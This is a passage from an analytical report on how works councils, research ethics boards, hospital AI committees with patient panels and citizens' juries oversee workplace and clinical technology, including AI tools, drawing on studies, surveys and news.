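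| Plants with a council compared with similar plants without one | Before robots | During adoption | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers who received training | 5 points higher | 14.5 points higher | 7 points higher |
| Value added per worker | 12% higher | 16% higher | 30% higher |

Only the training gap during adoption and the productivity gap afterwards are statistically significant. Findeisen and colleagues also warn that these comparisons between plants do not show that councils caused the gaps. A well-run company may be more likely to have an active council and also better at choosing robots and training people to work with them. The job retention result is better evidence of a causal effect because it comes from comparing the same workers before and after robots arrived, and comparing them with similar workers elsewhere. Interpreting it as causal still requires assuming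 that no other difference between plants with and without councils, such as better management, changed how robots affected jobs.

Findeisen and colleagues suggest that a council makes the employer take account of the losses of workers displaced by automation, so that only robots with a good return are worth buying. This would explain the higher productivity. But if councils discouraged weak projects, plants with councils should adopt robots less often, and the study found no sign of this. Perhaps employers replaced the weak projects with better ones, or the comparison was too imprecise to detect the difference.

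Protecting existing staff also disadvantages other people. Adopters with councils hired significantly fewer new workers around the time the robots arrived. Job applicants have no vote in works council elections, and a council answers to the people who elect it. In a shorter article in the journal *EconPol Forum*, Findeisen and colleagues also report that councils limited the earnings gains of employees outside production.

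The study is good evidence that councils do not keep technology out, but much weaker evidence on whether they delay it, because a plant that installed its robots six months late would still count as an adopter. Delay may also matter more for AI than for robots. A company plans a robot purchase well in advance and can negotiate in the meantime, whereas it could switch on an AI assistant tomorrow if it did not need anyone's agreement.

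### The dispute over reform

On 2 July 2026 the German government presented a package of 34 measures for growth and employment, one of which would make it easier and faster to introduce software, updates and technical systems. According to *German Government Reform Package* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the government does not want to fundamentally question co-determination. The government has not yet proposed a change to the wording of the Act, and expects employers' associations and unions to help develop proposals first.

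The union and employer sides both already had plans. Deutscher Juristentag (2026), the programme of a German lawyers' congress, mentions a complete draft Act that lawyers close to the unions published in April 2022, and an opinion by law professors that the employers' confederation BDA presented in early 2026. dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026) reported that in September 2026 employers called for faster procedures and a smaller role for councils in certain cases, so that companies could act more freely in a crisis or a restructuring. The metalworkers' union IG Metall rejected the idea, according to dpa-AFX's *IG Metall* (2026).

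Those who want wider rights argue that the Act has fallen behind the technology. In *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), the union confederation DGB calls for clear new rules on co-determination. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, concluded in *Drucksache 239/25 (Beschluss)* (2025) that piecemeal corrections would no longer be enough and the Act needed fundamental modernisation. Südwesttextil, a textile employers' association, objects that the Bundesrat's ideas would extend councils' powers considerably when companies need simpler and quicker procedures.

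The most far-reaching demand on AI comes from the political party Die Linke. Its parliamentary motion of 4 May, *Zwingende Mitbestimmungsrechte des Betriebsrats ausbauen* (2026), would require employers to get the works council's agreement whenever they introduce or use AI, and for every stage of processing employees' data. This would undo the Hesse ruling and give councils a veto even over tools that cannot monitor anyone.

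Employers can reasonably object that section 87(1) no. 6 makes them negotiate over a spreadsheet because it records attendance, and unions that it does not cover a tool that takes over half of a department's tasks if the tool keeps no records about individuals. A trigger based on how much a system changes people's work would fit AI better but be harder to apply, because an expert can check what a program records, while its effect on jobs has to be forecast.

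"Acceleration" could mean several things, some of which would weaken councils far more than others. A deadline for the conciliation board would shorten disputes without changing who decides, though it would slightly weaken the council's bargaining position, since an employer who faces a shorter wait has less reason to make concessions. Letting employers use software provisionally while talks continue would leave the council with something much closer to a right to consultation. An exemption for updates could remove much of the veto over AI unless it excluded changes that affect monitoring, because suppliers can deliver almost any new function as an update.

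*Gute Arbeit mit KI* (Fraunhofer IAO, 2026), published in November by the services union ver.di and a research institute, sets out ten joint principles for AI at work that seek to combine innovation with employees' interests. Unions have found it harder to agree with employers. By early December the DGB and the BDA had settled on a common position on what AI could do for the economy, but not on the role of co-determination, as *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reported. This left the government, which had hoped to build its reform on proposals from both sides, without a shared proposal on the central question.

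## Research ethics boards: lay members among experts

Nobody at an American university can override a refusal by its research ethics board, whereas a conciliation board can override a refusal by a German works council. But works councils consist entirely of elected employees. Scientists and clinicians usually hold most of the seats on an ethics board, so a lay member has only a small share in its veto. How much influence that gives the lay member depends partly on the voting rules and partly on what happens before the vote.

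### From protocol to vote

Suppose a university team has a federal grant to test a chatbot that answers cancer patients' questions about their diagnosis. Because the government is paying and the chatbot will interact with patients, the team needs an ethics board's approval before it starts. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* requires the board to have at least five members, including at least one non-scientist and at least one person with no personal or immediate-family tie to the institution. One person can meet both requirements, so a board of five could lawfully consist of one outsider and four of the university's own scientists.

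Neither the non-scientist nor the community member has to be a typical member of the public. Advisers to HHS noted that two federal regulators define "non-scientist" differently, although their rules use almost the same words. In *Community Member's Perspective*, Butcher (2020) describes joining the ethics board of Ochsner, a Louisiana health system, to represent the public after more than 50 years as a research scientist.

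The board can approve the chatbot study, require changes or refuse it. It can vote only if a majority of its members attend, including at least one non-scientist, and approval takes a majority of those present. The non-scientist can therefore be outvoted, for example by two scientists when three members of a five-member board meet. The outsider does not have to attend unless that person is also the only non-scientist. A sole non-scientist could hold up the board's work by staying away, but the board can prevent this by appointing another non-scientist.

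If the board refuses, it must give its reasons and let the team respond. The study also cannot start if the board does nothing. The head of a federal department can waive the rules for particular research if other procedures protect participants in line with the same ethical principles. This could let a study bypass the board, but the university can't waive the rules itself.

Once the study is running, the board can suspend or end its approval if the team breaks the board's conditions or participants suffer unexpected serious harm. It must also review riskier studies at least once a year, until only data analysis or routine follow-up remains.

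Many simpler studies never reach a meeting. For certain kinds of minimal-risk research, the chair or an experienced member chosen by the chair can approve a study alone, and that reviewer may be a scientist. The reviewer cannot refuse a study, because a refusal requires a full meeting with a non-scientist present.

A study run at several American institutions must also normally use a single board, so a community member in one city may judge research on patients in another.

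### Who speaks, and about what

Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012), in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, recorded 17 board meetings at large medical research centres and interviewed 15 community members (those with no tie to the institution) and 152 other members and staff. These boards assign each study to reviewers who examine it before the meeting. Community members were seldom the primary reviewer and were hesitant to take on that role. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than other members in those roles but paid more attention to confidentiality.

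Community members played a markedly greater role when they were not designated reviewers, even though designated reviewers had prepared the study. In those cases they concentrated on what the consent form disclosed. A likely reason is that a designated reviewer is expected to comment on the whole protocol, including doses and statistics, while anyone else can wait for a point they feel able to judge.

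*The Silent Majority*, based on board meetings at eight leading American medical centres, found that chairs and primary reviewers contributed substantially to the discussion of a study, but other members rarely did. It suggested that smaller boards could do the job equally well. A community member who speaks up about a study assigned to someone else therefore does something many of the experts don't.

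Votes are a poor guide to which members had influence. *The Curious Case of IRB Voting* (Stark, 2012) describes a year spent studying three boards whose members typically began with serious disagreements but almost always ended with a unanimous vote. Members argued from facts, from personal experience (for example, a father who would not understand the form) or from professional experience, which tended to persuade the others most. This puts lay members at a disadvantage on most subjects, but less so on consent forms, because a lay reader's failure to understand a sentence is evidence that the sentence is unclear.

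Klitzman interviewed 46 board chairs, administrators and members between 2007 and 2009 for *Institutional Review Board Community Members*. Some boards asked lay members only to read consent forms, while others let them lead the review of a whole protocol. One chair said that doctors cannot read a form as a layperson would, so the board asks its lay members and postpones the study if they find the form unclear. Lay members of that board therefore have something close to a delaying veto, although no rule gives them one. But only one of the seven ordinary members Klitzman interviewed was a non-scientist, so the interviews mainly show how other people see lay members.

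Non-scientists often see their job the same way. Allison, Abbott and Wichman (2008), in *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, surveyed 28 non-scientists and 135 scientists on the boards of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Among the 89% of non-scientists who responded, nearly three-quarters considered the consent document their primary duty.

In the NIH survey, two-thirds of the non-scientists and more than three-quarters of the scientists agreed that non-scientists represent the community's views. But in the meetings that Lidz and colleagues observed, community members seemed to be giving a non-scientific reading of the protocol and consent form more than representing a community.

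Boards recruit lay members in a way that makes them unlikely to be representative, most often through referrals from current members. Klitzman's interviewees described retired professionals, a malpractice lawyer and a former research director. Klitzman also cites a survey by Sengupta and Lo of 32 lay members, of whom 72% held advanced degrees. One chair was pleased that clergy on the board promoted studies in church and helped recruit participants, but this gives the clergy an interest in the research they are supposed to judge.

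Unlike an elected works council, a community member who joined the board because its chair knew them cannot claim to consent on behalf of others. A better reason to include community members is their distance from the project, but a former colleague or a volunteer recruiter is less distant.

### Why lay members leave the science to others

Lay members may defer because there are so few of them. An interviewee in *IRBs may be less effective if policies fail to address psychological dynamics* recommends that community members hold at least 25% of the seats and that one of them serve as co-chair. On a board of 15, that would mean four community members. Votes are rarely close, so the extra votes would seldom change a result, but lay members might find it easier to speak if they had allies. Small numbers cannot explain, however, why the same lay members speak up about consent forms but say little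 about research design.

Status probably matters more. In Sengupta and Lo's survey, 88% of respondents had at times felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists. The NIH boards offer a rough test of this explanation. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* reports that non-scientists on these boards felt that other members listened to them. If a lack of respect were the main problem, we would expect these non-scientists to take a broader view of their role, but most still put the consent form first. The comparison relies on members' own accounts, and NIH boards may differ from others in many ways.

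Chairs also decide who reviews what. Bruce Gordon, who chairs a board at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, complains in *Nurture input from community members* that community members "tend to get shunted" into tasks such as the consent form. Some lay members accept this division. One quoted in *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making* (Lidz, Candilis and colleagues, 2009) thought that lay people should be secondary reviewers, along with pharmacists, lawyers and nurses. The division can perpetuate itself, because correcting consent forms does not teach members to assess a trial's design. But community members were less active than their colleagues even when they were reviewers, so assigning them more studies would not be enough.

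Training is an obvious remedy, and 78% of Sengupta and Lo's respondents wanted more education. Klitzman found that most community members received little orientation, and one interviewee was told to do what everyone else was doing. In a more recent survey of 76 people familiar with recruitment to boards, over three-quarters reported that lay members got no training beyond what other members received. *Expert tips for retaining community members* describes a more deliberate approach at Duke University, where new members observe their first meeting without voting and become primary reviewers after three or four.

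A short course cannot teach a lawyer to judge a cancer trial, and experts also defer to others outside their own fields. One reviewer in the 2009 study by Lidz and colleagues looked up drugs on the internet and relied on the board's oncologist for the rest. Another said the board's physicians largely accept the science of an NIH protocol because "a lot of really good minds" have already examined it.

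Lay members' lack of specialist knowledge, reinforced by how chairs assign work, seems to explain the pattern best. Status then affects whose objections remain after discussion. However, the evidence is only observational. A better test would be to train a group of lay members, randomly assign some to lead reviews, and compare the changes they request with those the others request.

Lay members can often reasonably defer to experts on matters they cannot check themselves, such as sample size. But if lay members trust the physicians, and the physicians trust the funder's reviewers, an error the reviewers missed may pass through the board without anyone looking for it.

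### The complaint that boards cause delay for no proven benefit

Many researchers regard ethics review as a slow formality. *Chat-IRB?* lists inconsistency, delay and inefficiency among boards' problems, and proposes using language models to help screen applications. A few weeks' delay might be acceptable if boards reliably prevented harm, but nobody has measured how much harm they prevent. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, found that the regulators responsible for about 2,300 boards had not assessed how well boards protect participants. One regulator aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year. Inspections check whether boards follow the rules, which does not show whether they make participants safer.

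*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* argues that the system is deeply flawed, and cites observations by Lidz and colleagues of 104 protocol reviews. Boards requested changes to the consent document in 88% of reviews. Yet half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits, and 21% of reviews of studies with more than minimal risk did not address ways to reduce that risk, although boards must be satisfied on both points before they approve a study.

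These figures suggest that boards are better at improving documents than at weighing risks. But reviewers may have considered risks without raising them at the meeting. Early findings from the same project also indicated that boards gave most of their attention to risks and the quality of the research, so frequent changes to consent forms do not mean that the forms took up most of the discussion. The article also objects that boards often ask for changes to a study's design. That objection is less convincing, because the federal rules require procedures "consistent with sound research design", and a badly designed study exposes people to risk without producing useful results.

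Boards' defenders can point to Stark's finding that unanimous votes followed real disagreements, although she warns that the boards she studied were unusually open to scrutiny. They can also reply that injury records omit people who avoided harm because they never enrolled in a dangerous trial. GAO acknowledged that regulators had no validated measures and that boards are only one of several protections. Its suggestions included mock protocols. Planting errors in these protocols and comparing which errors lay and expert members noticed would also show what each group contributes. The regulators have since consulted experts on such measures but have not put new ones in place.

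The evidence on delay is also weaker than the complaints suggest. In the University of Oregon's *2025 IRB/RCS Survey Results* (2026), 14 comments praised timely review, but the question asked only about positive experiences. The university still recommended less redundancy and more staff. Critics are right that boards have not demonstrated their benefit, but this does not show that the benefit is small. Lay members do add to the delay when an unclear consent form postpones a study, but that seems worthwhile if participants would otherwise have misunderstood what they were agreeing to.

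### AI studies that a board may never see

The chatbot study needs review because patients will talk to the software. Much AI research instead uses existing data, and many of these studies fall outside the rules or qualify for an exemption. The table lists the main cases.

| Data used to train or test a model | Position under the federal rules |
|---|---|
| Old scans from which the researchers cannot readily identify anyone | No "human subject", so no board approval needed |
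| Identifiable information that is publicly available | Exempt |
| Private records that the researchers note down without identifiers | Exempt if they do not contact or re-identify anyone |
| Identifiable health records whose use federal health privacy rules already govern | Exempt, but the privacy rules still apply |
| Data the government collected for other purposes, in research by or for a federal agency | Exempt if certain privacy laws cover the data |

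These rules also do not cover a company that studies its users with its own money, unless a federal agency regulates the research. They do not cover a hospital that introduces an AI tool simply to treat patients, because they define research as work that aims to produce generalisable knowledge.

The exemptions make sense if the concern is harm to the people whose data is studied, because analysing an old scan does not expose the patient to another procedure. But these studies often involve no new consent form, so lay members lose the document they influence most.

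*Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI shifts risk from research subjects to the larger populations affected by its decisions. Under federal rules, boards should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", which excludes most of that risk from their assessment. In the chatbot study, the board can ask whether bad advice might hurt the participants, but it is not supposed to refuse the study because hospitals might later use the chatbot to replace nurses. A lay member might well be the first to raise that concern, and the chair could correctly rule it out.

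Universities have begun to ask applicants for more information about AI. *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (Huang, 2026) describes Emory University's process from an AI reviewer's point of view, without speaking for the university. The research team fills in a form that separates conventional machine learning from more advanced AI, and the form is then screened. If the study raises serious AI-specific concerns, a human expert advises the board, which makes the decision. A chatbot that gives patients unscripted advice would probably go to the expert, while a fixed model that analyses de-identified scans usually would not. Northeastern University introduced its own form in September 2025, which prompts researchers to describe risks such as bias and hallucinations (*New Form*, 2025). The forms should help, but boards still depend on applicants to describe their systems accurately.

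Huang also discusses a participant who asks to withdraw medical notes after a team has trained a language model on them. The team can delete the notes, but the model may retain some of the information, and retraining it may not be feasible. Huang advises teams to state these limits in the consent form and to promise retraining only if they can do it. A lay member can insist on such a statement without knowing how training works, but judging whether the model might reveal the notes to a later user takes an expert. The board's power to suspend a study is of limited use here too, because suspension removes nothing from a model the team has already trained and shared.

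Boards have unequal access to such expertise. *Research Ethics Boards/IRBs May Have Gaps in Expertise* (Kusterbeck, 2026) describes a 2025 review of research by Tumilty and colleagues, which found that boards can generally handle most types of study but may need new members or outside consultants in emerging fields. Boards tend to be more cautious about technologies such as AI until they understand the risks, and may demand precautions that later prove unnecessary. The earlier model predicts roughly this behavior from an uninformed body.

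*Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* reports interviews with people who serve on or support health research ethics committees in Tanzania. They said their training concentrated on conventional clinical research, and the head of one committee's secretariat was unsure how to support members when an AI study arrived. *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* notes that a 2017 review listed 106 ethics courses, none with targeted training on AI in healthcare. That count is too old to show much about current courses, but many serving members will have trained around that time.

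Lay members normally deal with difficult science by trusting the specialists beside them. With AI, those specialists may not understand the system either. An oncologist who has never evaluated a language model can judge whether a chatbot's advice about a tumour is correct, but may know no more than a retired teacher on the board about how often it will give different advice to the next patient. Both then depend on the reviewer with AI expertise, if the board has one.

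## Hospital committees: patients reviewing AI tools

Many hospitals have set up committees for AI tools used in ordinary treatment, which research ethics boards do not normally review. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (2022) describes a large health system where an AI committee oversees tools meant to improve care and the research board oversees those used in research. The two cooperate to ensure that at least one of them oversees each tool. Patients seldom have a vote on the AI committees.

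### From ethics advice to AI governance

Hospitals have long had clinical ethics committees, which usually advise on individual cases, such as whether to continue life support for a patient who cannot say what they want. The doctors remain responsible for the decision. An AI governance committee reviews a tool on behalf of everyone it will affect. Depending on the hospital, the committee can approve the tool, attach conditions or reject it.

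In early 2025 North Country Hospital, a small rural hospital in Vermont, was considering an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Physicians asked whether patients had to agree to it. According to Batchelder and Dale's *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*, the hospital's ethics committee recommended telling patients and getting their consent, and proposed a separate committee to set policy on AI. The AI committee includes clinicians, managers, and specialists in IT, compliance and medical ethics, but the article lists no patients. The article's account is favourable, but Dale co-chairs the AI committee and Batchelder's consultancy sponsored the article.

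Batchelder and Dale found that members with little or no experience of AI were useful because they asked how a tool would work in practice and what could go wrong. Patients could ask the same questions, and would know more than staff about what it is like to have a tool used in their care.

### A tool's route through a committee

Suppose someone at a hospital wants software that warns nurses when an inpatient is likely to deteriorate. They first fill in a request. At North Country, they describe the expected benefits, the data involved, the cost and who will be accountable, while the supplier completes a separate questionnaire about validation and bias testing. Under Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter*, the co-chairs also check whether the hospital already has something similar.

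Staff then decide how much scrutiny the tool needs. North Country has a fast track for administrative tools that play no part in diagnosis or other decisions about care. Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, would not fully assess software that transcribes a Zoom meeting, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a 'FURM' test on AI*. The deterioration warning would get a full review almost anywhere. But patients might also care about an "administrative" tool that predicts who will miss an appointment, especially if the clinic uses it to double-book their slots.

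The next step is to find out whether the software works on the hospital's own patients. Michigan's committee can have a new model run in the background for six months before deciding whether staff should use it. An ethical assessment, in which Stanford includes patients, may follow the technical one or take place alongside it.

Michigan's committee then votes to endorse the tool or defer it. Endorsement requires a unanimous vote of the voting members present, who must represent at least six of the nine voting units. The ethics representative alone could therefore delay the warning software. The hospital's Office of Patient Experience has no vote and attends only as a "consulting guest".

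After launch, North Country re-evaluates each tool every year and reviews it after major upgrades. The tool's business owner reports the results, so the committee relies partly on someone who may have wanted the tool adopted. The process for withdrawing a tool is less clearly defined. In slides hosted by CHCANYS, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American industry group, recommends an audit to decide whether to "maintain, refine or sunset" a system. Michigan's charter has no procedure for withdrawing an endorsement and no way for patients to reopen one.

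### Stanford's Patient Partner Panel

Stanford reviews proposed AI tools in what it calls a FURM assessment, for "fair, useful and reliable models". A university team called HEAL-AI does the ethical part. HEAL-AI's *Our Process* describes the team as small and without great technical mastery of machine learning. The team aims to finish each assessment within 30 days. It first asks the tool's proposers how the tool works and how it will fit into care, then interviews eight to ten people, including developers, clinicians and patients.

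The team also consults the Patient Partner Panel, a standing group of patients formed in autumn 2024. Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* describes a panel of 14 members with monthly focus groups. HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel* describes 10 members who meet in groups of four every couple of months. These schedules may be compatible, because monthly groups of four would include each of the ten members every two or three months.

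The team recruited the members from the hospital's existing programme for patient and family volunteers and pays them for their time. They had in-person training in the basics of AI and can attend further events. Some have had long careers in computer science, while others are new to the subject.

Before a focus group, members receive a plain-English explanation of what the tool does, why its proposers want it, what they know about its performance and how it might affect patients and staff. The group then meets on a video call, where a moderator helps members think aloud about what could go wrong ethically and what they would prefer to happen. Much of the discussion concerns questions of values, such as whether the hospital should ask for consent or how it should balance missed cases against false alarms.

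Suppose the warning software monitors 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will deteriorate. On a sensitive setting, it catches 45 of them and raises 200 false alarms. On a stricter setting, it catches 35 and raises 50 false alarms. The panel can say whether catching ten more patients seems worth 150 more false alarms, each of which might mean waking someone for a blood test.

The ethicists analyse the transcripts of the interviews and focus groups for recurring themes, especially points where developers, staff and patients want different things. They write a draft report with recommendations, which the whole panel can comment on. A group of AI ethics experts checks it for gaps. The final version goes to the proposers and to the hospital's Data Science Executive Committee, which decides whether to go ahead.

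Patients' objections therefore reach the executive committee in a report written by somebody else. The panel sees the draft, which is a good safeguard against misrepresentation, but it can only suggest changes. HEAL-AI also coaches the proposers to make the strongest possible case for their plan, so an objection is probably more likely to change the plan than to stop it. The lab does report that its work sometimes helps the hospital refuse a tool. HEAL-AI's *Resources* lists published examples of the lab's work, including assessments of an ambient scribe and of software that drafts appeals when an insurer refuses to pay.

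*Engaging Patients in AI Governance* (Mello, Nag and colleagues, 2026) concludes that involving patients is feasible and valuable. It reports that after a year, patients were giving useful advice "without compromising the timeliness of assessments", and those with long experience of the hospital could point out problems in how its staff worked. According to Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford's Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care*, the news outlet STAT reported that patients had influenced decisions involving excessive alerts, missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws.

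All four authors have a stake in the programme, because Mello and Danton Char run the lab and the other two are patients on the panel. They are well placed to know what happened, but not to judge it independently. A stronger test would be to have separate teams assess the same tools, some with the panel and some without, and compare how long they took and what they recommended. It would also help to know how often the executive committee acted on an objection that only the patients had raised.

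The panel fits both the argument from consent and the argument from distance better than most lay bodies do. Its members may be treated with the tools they discuss, and their careers do not depend on a project's success. Mello told STAT that clinicians and managers can easily "fall in love with technological solutions". But the members do not answer to other patients, and the organisation whose tools they review supplied the pool they were recruited from. Research boards often find lay members in a similar way, through people they already know.

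### A seat on the committee

Kim, Hasan and colleagues (2025) studied a Canadian hospital system that gave patients a more formal role in AI governance. According to *Building Practical AI Governance in Healthcare*, a summary of their article in *npj Digital Medicine*, the organisation was already using several AI tools but had no unified way of governing them, and nobody provided ethical oversight of AI in clinical practice. Staff helped design a new committee in workshops. It includes patient representation alongside clinical, technical, ethical and research members.

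Workshop participants also agreed that this committee would oversee AI, while heads of department would still decide which tools to adopt. Neither patients nor the other members of the Canadian committee therefore have a veto. Participants wanted every member to have basic technical knowledge, which could rule out some patients unless the hospital provides training.

The table compares these arrangements with the Mayo Clinic's. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* describes the clinic's patient and community board.

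| Hospital | Patients' part | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Health Care | Paid panel advises the ethicists | Executive committee |
| Canadian hospital system | Representation on the oversight committee | Heads of department |
| Mayo Clinic | Advisory board comments on projects that staff bring to it | Institutional leadership |
| Michigan Medicine | No patient vote; patient experience office attends when invited | AI committee endorses by unanimous vote |
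| North Country Hospital | No patient members listed | AI committee recommends; management oversees adoption |

A British consortium that develops and deploys healthcare AI goes further than most by including patients, alongside clinicians and scientists, on the committee that oversees its proposals. Two of those patients and a colleague describe the arrangement in a guest blog for Understanding Patient Data.

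A seat on a committee does not guarantee that patients will have influence. *Evaluation of the Implementation and Contribution of Patient Partners* (2026), on a university hospital in Québec, cites research showing that patients' influence depends on having a clear role, access to information, real authority, and colleagues who are willing to listen.

### How many hospitals do this

In 2024, 66% of American hospitals that used predictive AI said a dedicated committee or task force was responsible for evaluating it, according to ASTP/ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal analysis. Since 71% of hospitals used such AI, that is a little under half of all hospitals. Only about half of the hospitals invited to the survey replied, although the analysts adjusted for differences between respondents and non-respondents.

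Other surveys give different figures because their respondents and questions differ. Censinet (2025), a company that sells risk management to hospitals, announced that 84% of 51 healthcare organisations had an AI governance committee. In HFMA's *Health system adoption of AI outpaces internal governance and strategy* (2025), nearly 70% of finance chiefs reported some governance structure, but only 18% of health systems had both a mature structure and a complete AI strategy.

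The federal figures do not show how many committees include patients. The closest evidence comes from *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science*, a survey of 36 American medical research centres, 21 of which also answered for an affiliated hospital. Senior leaders helped make decisions about generative AI at 94% of the centres. Patients and community representatives took part significantly less often.

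In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued guidance with CHAI that a hospital can follow without appointing a patient to its AI team. Under *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, the team "could include" people who reflect the needs of those affected, such as staff, patients and caregivers. The guidance is somewhat firmer on disclosure, stating that hospitals should tell patients when AI directly affects their care, where appropriate, and obtain consent where relevant. By contrast, *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (2026), a review of published frameworks, lists patients among the people who should sit on a governance committee.

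In May 2026, CHAI (2026) published playbooks to help hospitals apply the guidance. The Joint Commission launched a certification programme about a week later. Certification is voluntary and covers how a hospital governs AI, not the quality of particular tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

### What would turn the panel's objection into a veto

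Stanford's panel would have to reach decisions of its own before it could exercise a veto. Four people thinking aloud produce a transcript rather than a decision, so the panel would need a quorum, a voting rule and a way to send its decisions directly to the executive committee. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (2026) argues that patient participation remains consultative unless somebody in the organisation is responsible for receiving and acting on it.

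The hospital would also have to list the tools that could not go live without the panel's approval. That list should cover updates, because 80% of hospitals with predictive AI get at least some of it from the supplier of their electronic health records. North Country expects its new supplier, Epic, to release many more AI features before the hospital switches over in spring 2027, and a panel that reviewed only new purchases would miss most of them.

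A 30-day limit would need a default outcome in case the panel hadn't decided by then. If the default were approval, proposers could gain by sending information late, though counting the 30 days only from when the panel has a complete file would reduce this problem. If the default were refusal, an overworked panel could block everything by accident, and extra members would help with that. The panel would also need monitoring results and the right to suspend a tool if the results were bad.

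Michigan's rules require endorsement to be unanimous, so giving one patient a vote would let that patient block it. But the committee needs only six of its nine voting units to meet, so it could vote when the patient was away. A patient veto would therefore require compulsory attendance as well as unanimity. American research boards require a non-scientist to attend, but the other members can outvote that person.

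Even then, the veto would rest on hospital policy, which the hospital could change. Michigan's charter says that sponsors "should" seek endorsement, and the IT department looks to the committee for guidance before committing resources. Only a law or some other outside requirement could make a refusal binding.

### Whether patients should have one

The best argument against a patient veto is that delaying a good tool can harm other patients. The *AMA DiMe Phase 1 Landscape Report*, published by the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society, says that AI-supported stroke imaging doubled the rate of thrombectomy, the removal of a blood clot, across 26 British hospitals. If a hospital performs five thrombectomies a month and the software would double that, each month without it deprives five people of the treatment. It would be hard to justify giving a few volunteers the final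 word on such a tool.

Few tools have evidence that strong, though. AMA and DiMe find that only a small number of health systems have turned AI's abilities into measurable clinical benefits. Patient review need not add much delay either. Stanford's whole ethical assessment should take 30 days, while Michigan may test a model in the background for six months. A greater risk than delay is that patients would refuse a good tool outright.

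*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (2026) gives some idea of how patient reviewers might use a veto. It surveyed 21 members of hospitals' patient and family advisory councils, 20 of them white and 17 with a degree. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their understanding of how developers build AI models at 2.7. They strongly favoured telling all patients how hospitals use AI (4.5) but were neutral about a right to opt out (3.3). They firmly rejected letting AI make treatment decisions by itself (1.4).

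These members might therefore approve most tools but refuse all autonomous ones, perhaps including the AI agent that Utah is testing for renewing prescriptions. An engineer could object that this ignores the agent's safety record. The members could reply that they want a human to be responsible for their treatment even if the software makes fewer mistakes.

A collective veto matters less when each patient can refuse a tool. A doctor can switch off an ambient scribe for one patient, and North Country provides an opt-out or an alternative where needed. But patients on the same ward cannot each choose how many false alarms the nurses receive.

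The harm from delay also depends on whom the tool is for. ASTP/ONC found that among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it to simplify or automate billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024. Delaying a billing tool costs the hospital money, which may matter a great deal to a small rural one, but it rarely delays anyone's treatment. A patient veto would be easiest to defend for such tools, but a fast track like North Country's gives them the least scrutiny.

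## Citizens' juries: random selection, witnesses and a verdict

A citizens' jury has to reach its own conclusions, usually by voting after several days of briefings and discussion. When Stanford's patient panel discusses an AI tool, by contrast, ethicists write up what the members said. Jurors depend on the organisers, who can influence the outcome at almost every step.

### From the question to the official response

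Whoever commissions the jury normally sets the question, and this may be their greatest influence. In 2016 the government of South Australia asked a jury "under what circumstances, if any" the state could store other countries' nuclear waste, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*. The words "if any" allowed the jury to refuse altogether. A British jury on devices that read brain signals had to say how to make the most of the benefits while managing the risks, a question that assumes people will use the devices (Nesta's *A citizens' jury exploring public views on neurotechnology and neurodata*).

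Few people invited by lot accept, and those who do differ from the rest, so random selection alone does not produce a cross-section of the public. For an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organiser's own report, records that 734 people answered a questionnaire and 177 of them volunteered for all four days. People with a degree made up 44% of those who answered but 49% of the volunteers. The organisers then held a lottery, weighting each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group closer to the population in age, sex, education and political position. Graduates got 37.5% of the 40 seats. A weighted lottery corrects only for the characteristics the organisers include, and this one did not include whether people liked or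 feared AI, although the questionnaire had asked about this.

South Korea balanced a panel by opinion in 2017, when its government asked citizens whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, a nine-member committee surveyed 20,000 people and found 5,981 who were interested in taking part. It selected 500 of them by gender, age and whether they supported construction, opposed it or were undecided, and 471 voted.

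The Korean panel also shows how organisers can share control of the briefing material. The committee wrote two chapters of a 70-page sourcebook, on the procedure and on nuclear power, and each camp wrote a chapter arguing its case. Half the copies had the camps' chapters in reverse order, so that neither side always came first. Nuclear experts checked the figures, but nobody reviewed the rest of the arguments. A camp could still have misled readers, for example by leaving out an unfavourable figure.

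The choice of witnesses affects which doubts members hear. At the Swiss assembly, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory lecture on AI and spoke again the next day. He was also one of the organisers, and the Center helped fund the event. The assembly later proposed lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL among its examples. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they might have wanted more research funding whoever had spoken. Even so, a lecturer with nothing to gain would have been a better choice.

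Members may also get few chances to question witnesses. In Korea, groups of nine or ten had an hour to discuss each topic and agree on one question for each camp. Each camp had two minutes to answer its question, its opponents two minutes to rebut, and the camp one minute to reply. Many participants complained that an hour was too short, and choosing the questions took up much of it.

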